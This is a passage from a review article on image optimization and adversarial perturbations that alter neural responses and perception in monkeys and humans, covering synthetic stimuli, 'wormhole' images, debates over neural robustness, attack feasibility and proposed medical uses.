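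In six new people, the first set produced significantly more amygdala activity than the original photographs. The second set produced less, but the drop was not statistically significant. The team also selected the 65 photographs with the highest predicted response and the 65 with the lowest from a pool of 72,000. Neither synthetic set differed significantly in the activity it produced from the photographs selected for the same goal. Cowley and colleagues' comparison in monkey V4 gave a similar result.

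The scans also showed that V4 responded more to the synthetic images than to the matching photographs, whether the goal was to raise or lower amygdala activity. Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images' bright colors and textures may be responsible.

In another scanner test, synthetic images did outperform natural ones, but on a different measure, category selectivity. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) introduced BrainDiVE, which uses an encoding model to guide a diffusion model. In *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex*, Henderson, Luo and colleagues (2026) then showed BrainDiVE images to 12 new people.

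Selectivity depends on the gap between a region's responses to its preferred category and to other categories. Suppose photographs of faces produce a response of 2 in a face area and photographs of houses produce 1. If synthetic faces also produce 2 but synthetic houses produce only 0.5, selectivity is higher even though the response to faces is the same.

Mukherjee, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing salient, naturalistic “super-stimuli” with deep generative models*, combined brain scans with a memory test. They made images for V1 and V4 using XDREAM's evolutionary search, scoring the images by a model's predictions. For the control images, they shuffled the scores in each generation, so selection was random. In scans of five people, images for V1 produced more activity near V1 than images for V4 did, and images for V4 produced more activity further along the visual system. Ten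 people then had to spot when a picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier. They were more accurate with V4 images than with control images, but V1 images didn't improve accuracy. The team didn't test whether either kind of image outperformed the best photographs.

### Images tested only on models

In many other studies, researchers relied on predicted responses. In the original BrainDiVE study, they ran no new scans and checked the images with a classifier and human raters. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021) describes an earlier method that used BigGAN to generate images predicted to excite particular regions. *BrainACTIV* introduces a way to edit a photograph to raise or lower a region's predicted response while preserving the picture's structure.

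*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports images for seven regions, all made with the same settings. The images for V1 had small edges, those for V4 had larger curves, and those for a motion area had streaks like frozen movement. The match with known preferences suggests that the model learned something real about each region, but it doesn't show how strongly a brain would respond to them.

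Chen and colleagues' images for visual cortex also belong in this group. For most people and regions, a second model not used in the search predicted stronger responses to these images than to the best photographs. These predictions need testing because fMRI models, like models of single neurons, become less accurate on unfamiliar images. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026) reports that the errors grow as the test images differ more from those used to fit the model.

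### From human faces to monkey faces

Yuan and colleagues also showed their altered faces to people. They had fitted their encoding model of 22 face-selective monkey neurons to responses to about 1,000 pictures of objects, using features from ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. In the most successful version of their method, they altered a human face to minimize

L(x) = ‖r̂(x) − p‖² + roughness

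Here r̂(x) lists the 22 predicted responses to image x, and p lists the neurons' average responses to monkey faces. Roughness is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels, and including it discourages fine noise. The largest changes averaged 28 gray levels, about half the 53 needed to replace a human face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces.

The team also altered monkey faces to look human and tried to turn random noise into human faces. Online participants judged whether each picture showed a human or a monkey or, for the noise images, whether it showed a face. Half the pictures were unaltered, and the analysis included only participants who were more than 95% accurate on those.

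Participants had plenty of time to judge the pictures. According to the methods section, each picture stayed up for 1.5 seconds and there was no time limit for answering, but according to the main text, participants saw it for one second and had up to four seconds to answer.

The table shows how often the largest changes succeeded. For neurons, success means that the classifier of their responses chose the target category.

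| Direction | Monkey neurons, best method | People, best method | People, most successful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% (translation network) | 64% (model of 22 neurons) | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% (blending) | 77% (blending) | 31% |
| Noise to human face | 91% (blending) | 94% (blending) | 18% |

The controls included blurred, noisy and scrambled pictures, as well as pictures with the designed changes flipped upside down. These affected people's judgments much less than the best methods did, so people were not just guessing because the pictures were degraded. But based on the neurons' responses, many degraded monkey faces also counted as human, so Yuan and colleagues could not interpret the neural result for the monkey-to-human changes. The evidence that monkey faces can be made to look human therefore comes from people's judgments.

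Blending, which needs no neural data, worked best on people in two of the three directions. The encoding model did better than blending only at turning human faces into monkey faces, where the difference was significant. It succeeded far more often with people than with monkey neurons (19%), but the two rates are hard to compare because the classifier used a small sample of neurons while people could use their whole visual system. However, images that were more successful with the neurons also tended to fool more people. This correlation was as high as it could be, given how much people disagreed with each other.

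### Images made for ordinary networks

Yuan and colleagues made images to fool 14 artificial networks without using neural data. These images were generally ineffective on both monkey neurons and people. Elsayed and colleagues had earlier found that such images could bias people's answers, but only under severe time pressure, when accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to about 65%.

Much smaller image changes fooled the networks than fooled people. To succeed half the time, an attack on the networks needed an average change of about 1.4 gray levels to make human faces pass as monkey faces, and 2.1 for the reverse. The best methods for people needed about 27 and 23 gray levels, which makes the gap about 19-fold for human faces and 11-fold for monkey faces. Yuan and colleagues describe it as more than a hundredfold because they measured squared changes. The gap probably overstates how much more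 robust people are, because only the networks faced a white-box attack.

With noise images, the result reversed. The networks needed a larger change than replacing the noise with a photograph of a face would have required. One reason may be that people only had to choose between "face" and "non-face", while the networks had to prefer the human-face category over 1,000 others. Gradient ascent may also have failed to find the best changes.

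Models fitted only to the monkey neurons' responses to unaltered pictures also predicted the neurons' responses to altered pictures poorly. They did about as poorly when fitted to one kind of unaltered picture and tested on another, so the problem was not specific to deceptive images. It persisted across eight networks and, for one of them, four fitting methods.

The model used to design the images was not very accurate. The paper reports in one place that it explained about 40% of the variance in responses to new pictures, and in another that its average correlation was 0.4, which would correspond to only 16% of the variance.

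### Robust networks and human categories

An attack on human perception does not require neural data, even though the images made for Yuan's 14 networks failed. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using only the category labels of a robust ResNet-50, and the changes strongly affected what people reported seeing.

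The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The researchers had altered some pictures to make the network give any wrong answer, and others to make it give a particular wrong one. They used simple trials with circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for this.

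The main tests used perturbations of up to ε = 30, or an average change of about 20 gray levels. A perturbation of that size is 30 times as large as those people failed to detect in Guo and colleagues' test, and much more noticeable than the barely visible changes that steered groups of IT sites. But it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, which is about ε = 130. Random changes as large as ε = 30 generally don't affect which category people see.

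At ε = 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category, but random guessing among nine labels would give 89% wrong answers. The targeted changes are better evidence that people saw a different animal, because people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. A standard ResNet-50 produced no such effect, so the effect depended on robust training.

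Blending did no better than unaltered photographs at these sizes, although it had worked well in Yuan's experiment. Faces share a layout, so a faint second face can line up with the first. Photographs of a dog and a crab usually have little in common, so a weak blend probably leaves the dog easy to recognize.

The effect also held for other starting pictures. People chose the intended category 55% of the time when the starting pictures were photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when they were random noise. The figure for noise calls for caution because some of those pictures didn't look convincingly like their target, and people had to choose one of the nine animals, so even a vague resemblance could decide the answer. In further tests, viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the alterations disrupted people's judgments.

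Training the network with perturbations of size 3 worked best overall. Image changes from a network trained at size 1 had less effect on people, and those from a network trained at size 10 had to be larger to disrupt judgments as often. To compare people with a network fairly, the researchers tested the images on a second robust network, trained from a different random start. Perturbations had to be roughly twice as large for people to make as many errors as this network.

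Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo call the altered images "wormholes" because a short distance in pixel values separates very different percepts. They did not record neural activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the images push neurons beyond their natural response range. A picture of a dog altered to look like a cat may produce the same activity as an ordinary picture of a cat.

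## What the results show about biological vulnerability

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed which animal people saw but did not record from neurons, while the monkey experiments changed neurons' firing rates without testing perception. Anyone arguing that optimized images are dangerous has to connect these two kinds of result. The argument would be that optimized images push single neurons past their usual range, that perception and behavior depend on these neurons, and that the images could therefore mislead or even harm an animal.

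### From a neuron to an animal's judgment

There is good support for the claim that images can drive single neurons beyond their usual range, if "usual" refers to the responses to the reference images in a given experiment and a recording site counts as a neuron. Bashivan and colleagues drove many V4 sites beyond that range, and Gaziv and colleagues did so at two of their three example sites in IT. But the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so their behavior doesn't show how the images looked to them.

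Other experiments provide evidence that perception depends on IT. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Kar (2026) used the motion aftereffect, an illusion in which watching movement makes an object seen afterward appear shifted. The object's position decoded from monkey IT activity shifted in the same way as people's reports, although the object's pixels had not changed. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that IT activity causes the perceived shift.

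Stimulating IT directly is a better test of cause. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, showed two monkeys pictures from a seven-step series and had them choose which end of the series each picture matched. On some trials, an electrode delivered electrical pulses to IT. A model had predicted how much stimulation at each site would shift the monkeys' choices. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual shifts but were generally too large. In a follow-up with one monkey, stimulation shifted choices in the intended direction, but the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043). Declining signal quality prevented the same test in the other monkey.

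*Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues made inferior temporal (IT) neurons in two monkeys sensitive to light and implanted small LEDs over them. In each trial, a picture changed slightly for 150 milliseconds, and in half of the trials an LED switched on during the change. The monkeys earned a reward for correctly reporting whether they had been stimulated. An algorithm then evolved picture changes that made the monkeys report stimulation when there had been none.

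Random picture changes led to false reports in about 3% to 6% of trials. The most effective evolved changes did so in about 70%, even though the monkey lost a reward for each false report. The researchers ended a search once a family of similar images had produced more than 60% false reports over at least 12 showings, so chance probably inflated the 70% figure a little. But repeating the whole search for the same picture and cortical site days or weeks later led to similar images. Stimulation of IT apparently looked to the monkeys much like a change in the picture.

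These results support the claim that perception depends on IT, but they come from stimulating far more than one neuron. Each LED activated about a cubic millimeter of cortex, which contains tens of thousands of cells. The effect also depended on the picture the animal was viewing. When Shahbazi and colleagues stimulated the same site during different pictures, the image changes that matched the effect of stimulation had almost no added objects in common. So even if an optimized image drives a face-selective neuron past its usual range, the animal won't necessarily see a face.

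There is also direct evidence that optimized images can mislead. Shahbazi's evolved images fooled monkeys, and images by Yuan and colleagues fooled people. But this evidence doesn't depend on extreme firing rates. Yuan's most successful model-based method aimed for the neurons' average response to monkey faces, an ordinary brain state. Conversely, an image that drives one neuron to a record rate may not change what the animal sees. None of these experiments tested whether an image can harm an animal.

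### A puzzle about robustness

Guo and colleagues described an apparent paradox in which primate vision seems robust, yet its neurons are far more sensitive to small image changes than expected. The researchers suggested that behavior may be less robust than people believe, or that the IT population or a later brain area may correct the errors of individual neurons.

The belief that vision is robust comes largely from tests with ordinary disruptions, which don't search for the most damaging change. For example, in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) found that human perception and monkey IT remained robust when videos disrupted an object's appearance but preserved its motion. In Guo's experiment, random noise and blends with other photographs changed the responses of IT sites much less than model-designed changes of the same size did. If the researchers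 had tested only noise, the same neurons would have seemed robust.

Human behavior has proved more fragile than many expected. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv et al., 2023), the conference version of the "wormholes" study, describes people's sensitivity as approaching that of robust networks. However, the main tests used changes of up to ε = 30, three times the largest size Guo used on neurons. People might also be vulnerable to smaller changes, since the researchers didn't refine their images using people's answers. Guo and colleagues had nearly tripled the effect on neurons through several days of refinement, and they proposed the same kind of repeated search for human or animal judgments.

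Lonnqvist and colleagues rejected the paradox, arguing that it arises only if IT uses a sparse code, in which a few neurons represent each object category. If many neurons represent each category, an image can disrupt one neuron's response without causing the animal to misidentify the object. More generally, they argued that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust visual system.

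A system of fairly robust neurons can still make a mistake, because small changes in many neurons add up. Suppose a later area tells dogs from cats by adding up the activity of 1,000 neurons, each of which responds 0.5 standard deviations more strongly to dogs on average. The total for an average dog is then 500 of these standard deviations higher than for an average cat. An image change that raises one neuron's response by four standard deviations moves the total by less than 1% of that difference, so one fragile neuron has little effect on the total. But a change that raises every neuron's response by slightly more than 0.25 standard deviations moves an average cat past the midpoint, even though no single neuron's response is unusual.

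This kind of pooling protects the system without a special error-correction mechanism, but it works less well the more neurons an attack shifts in the same direction. Guo's attacks did not limit these side effects on other neurons, and neurons with similar preferences would probably shift together. Even under a strict limit on side effects, Gaziv's images produced larger ones than the model had predicted.

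The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the field no longer treats IT neurons as pure category detectors, and their second explanation allows for protection at the population level. Lonnqvist and colleagues assumed that the altered images had not fooled Guo's monkey, which nobody had tested. Their objection shows that fragile perception doesn't follow from fragile neurons, but it doesn't show that perception is robust.

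### Many IT states, one percept

Another possibility, which Gaziv and colleagues call degeneracy, is that many different states of IT produce much the same percept. Perturbations could then change IT activity greatly without needing correction, because the changes would make little difference to what the animal sees.

In a simple linear model, a later area computes Wr, where r lists the activity of IT neurons and W is a matrix of weights. Any change Δ in IT activity for which WΔ = 0 leaves the result the same. A choice among nine animals, for example, depends on at most eight differences between their scores. If IT activity has 1,000 independent dimensions, changes along at least 992 independent directions have no effect on this choice. Some of these changes could still affect other aspects of perception, such as the animal's color or pose, so getting the same choice doesn't prove that the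 percept stayed the same.

Guo's detection test gives some support to this idea. Fifty people saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. They performed at chance with perturbations of ε = 1. They were paying attention, because they were 97% accurate on occasional trials with obviously different pictures. Perturbations of this size measurably changed firing in monkey IT, but the comparison is indirect because the judgments and the recordings came from different species.

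IT activity also changes while a percept stays the same in binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different image, a person usually perceives one at a time, switching every few seconds. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) reports that neurons in IT and prefrontal cortex alternate between representing the seen and unseen images about every 60 milliseconds, even while perception is steady. Researchers who measured only IT activity during one of these brief periods could easily misjudge which image the viewer perceived.

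To separate these explanations, researchers could train monkeys to categorize pictures, record from many IT sites and search for small image changes that alter the monkeys' choices. They would refit the model after each session, as Guo and colleagues did, and also show the monkeys changes designed for single sites. The explanations predict different results when a perturbation strongly affects individual neurons:

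| Explanation | Overall IT activity | Category decoded from IT | Monkey's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior is fragile | Shifts | Changes | Changes |
| The IT population corrects errors | Barely shifts | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| A later area corrects errors | Shifts | Changes | Stays the same |
| Many IT states produce one percept | Shifts | Stays the same | Stays the same |

More than one explanation could be true, perhaps for different pictures or perturbation sizes. The experiment would also need far more than the 21 sites Guo recorded, because a small sample could miss a shift in the rest of the population. If the search failed to change the monkeys' choices, the attack might have been too weak, and their vision might not be robust. To check this, researchers could run the same search on an artificial network, using only its noisy choices and the same number of images.

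### Malfunction or tuning peak

A neuron that fires at an unusually high rate may be working normally and responding to a purer form of its preferred pattern than natural scenes provide. Aaron Batista, a bioengineer who was not involved in the 2019 V4 study, told MIT News that it was as if the neuron's "ideal image suddenly leaped into focus".

The shapes of tuning curves support this view. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, when the search had raised firing strongly, most curves with a significant effect were bell-shaped, and they tended to peak closer to the evolved image than curves from weaker searches did. In the V4 models of Karantzas and colleagues, predicted firing also changed gradually as computer-rendered images became more or less similar to the images that most and least activated a neuron. A malfunction might instead produce sudden jumps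 in firing that have little to do with the neuron's ordinary tuning.

There is a stronger case for calling the response a malfunction when small changes to a photograph cause it. Guo and colleagues altered pictures from categories that IT sites didn't prefer so that they drove the sites harder than pictures from preferred categories did. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred categories. All the recorded sites were vulnerable, and at the three sites tested in more detail, the researchers found an effective small change for most starting photographs. If a later area used such a neuron's firing rate as evidence of a category, it would get the wrong answer.

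An image can differ only slightly from a photograph in its pixel values and still be unlikely to occur in nature. Photographs almost never differ from one another by the pattern an optimizer would choose, so evolution and experience may have done little to make neurons insensitive to it. Also, if a perturbation slightly strengthens a contour that a neuron responds to strongly, the neuron is signaling that contour correctly. Its response is wrong only if its function is to signal the object's category.

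"Tuning peak" is the better description for images synthesized from scratch. Whether it also fits barely visible changes depends on how the rest of the brain uses the neuron's activity, and researchers haven't measured that.

### What an attack on chosen neurons requires

An attacker who wanted to control particular neurons in someone's brain would first need recordings from those neurons. Even with two or three implanted arrays per monkey, Gaziv and colleagues had only about ten usable sites per experiment. Brain scans don't require surgery, but they would let an attacker target only regions or voxels that contain huge numbers of neurons.

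The target would also have to cooperate for hours. Gaziv's team showed monkeys images 20,000 to 22,000 times to fit one model, and Guo's team had trained its model on about 100,000 samples by the last day of its experiment. Shahbazi's method doesn't need a model of the neurons, but each final image took 30,000 to 50,000 trials over 14 to 20 working days. In all three experiments, the animal had to keep its gaze near a fixed point, and the researchers discarded trials in which it looked away.

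The recordings must then stay stable long enough to use. Two to four days before each stimulation session, Mehrer and colleagues recorded responses to 4,000 images so they could match their model to the electrodes again.

No single perturbation worked across photographs in Gaziv's model, so each new picture needs its own optimization. At five glances per second and 5,000 steps per search, natural viewing would require 25,000 steps per second. The perturbation would have to be in place almost as soon as the eyes landed, because the measured IT response begins about 70 milliseconds later. A network trained to produce perturbations in one pass could be much faster, but it would still need data on where the person was looking.

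Attacking an artificial network is far easier with white-box access. The attacker can calculate exact gradients, repeat the search without tiring the target and test the result privately before using it. For each unit and photograph, Guo and colleagues ran 100 searches of at least 250 steps and kept the best result. Copies of the network have the same weights, so an attack that succeeds on one works on all of them.

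Better brain models could reduce the recording required, but choosing the right one is difficult. The Kempner Institute post describes hundreds of models that predict visual responses equally well, but the leading ones differ in how well their images control neurons. An attacker who picked a model by its prediction score might therefore discover that its images control neurons poorly only after testing them on a brain.

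These obstacles apply to attacks on chosen neurons. Changing which object people see is easier, because Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo needed only a robust network, not data from their participants' brains. But they changed the images more than is done to alter the activity of single neurons, and someone who compared the original and altered photographs would probably notice the difference.

### Transfer between individuals and lasting effects

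Some effects transfer between individuals. Images designed from some volunteers' scans activated the same brain regions in other people, and Yuan and colleagues used recordings from 22 neurons in one monkey to design images that changed human judgments. These results involve regions and categories that different brains share. But an individual neuron has no exact counterpart in another brain, and no experiment appears to have shown that an image tailored to a neuron in one animal can precisely control a chosen neuron in another.

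Images can also transfer much better from brains to artificial networks than in the other direction. In Yuan's experiment, images designed from monkey neurons to make human faces look like monkey faces fooled a group of artificial networks 80% to 100% of the time, even when the changes were the smallest used in the main test. Images designed for those networks had almost no effect on monkey neurons or people. The brain-based images came from a model built on an artificial network, which may be why they worked well on other networks.

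Much less is known about effects that last after an image disappears. The long gaps between original and altered photographs in Guo's experiment kept adaptation from distorting the immediate response, but they don't show whether the images cause lasting change. Researchers could test for lasting change by measuring a neuron's response to the same ordinary photographs before, just after and a day after repeated exposure to optimized images. A comparison group would need to see unaltered photographs equally often, since ordinary viewing also causes adaptation and learning.

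Shahbazi's repeated searches gave similar results, which suggests that the perceptual effects of stimulating IT remained stable for about a month. But the searches used light delivered directly to the cortex, so they don't show whether optimized images have lasting effects.

### Proposed medical uses

The idea of using optimized images as therapy dates back at least to the 2019 V4 study. MIT News reported that the approach might one day help treat mood disorders such as depression, because IT sends signals to the amygdala, which helps process emotion. Bashivan said this would depend on having a good model of the neurons involved. DiCarlo returned to the idea in a lecture, describing a clinical benefit as a future possibility (abstract on World Wide, *Do contemporary, machine-executable models of primate sensory systems unlock the ability*, 2025).

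Gaziv and colleagues speculate that subtle perturbations could change activity in the amygdala or prefrontal cortex without much affecting perception. This would work only if IT activity that makes little difference to perception still affects those areas. Harmful influence of this kind could be hard to notice, but that is equally speculative.

Several steps in this process remain untested. Researchers would have to show that a precise change in IT produces a useful change in the amygdala, that this improves a patient's mood, and that the benefit outlasts the images. They would also need to compare optimized images with ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues raised amygdala activity with synthetic images, but photographs selected for the same purpose worked about as well.

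Visual prostheses are closer to medical use, although they stimulate the brain through implants instead of images. *AI优化视觉皮层假体电刺激模式* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in a 27-year-old man blinded by a brain injury. Researchers used a neural network to choose electrical pulses for a 96-electrode implant in his visual cortex. The chosen patterns produced the intended brain activity more accurately than other methods did, and with less current. The activity recorded from his cortex also predicted what he saw better than the stimulation settings did.
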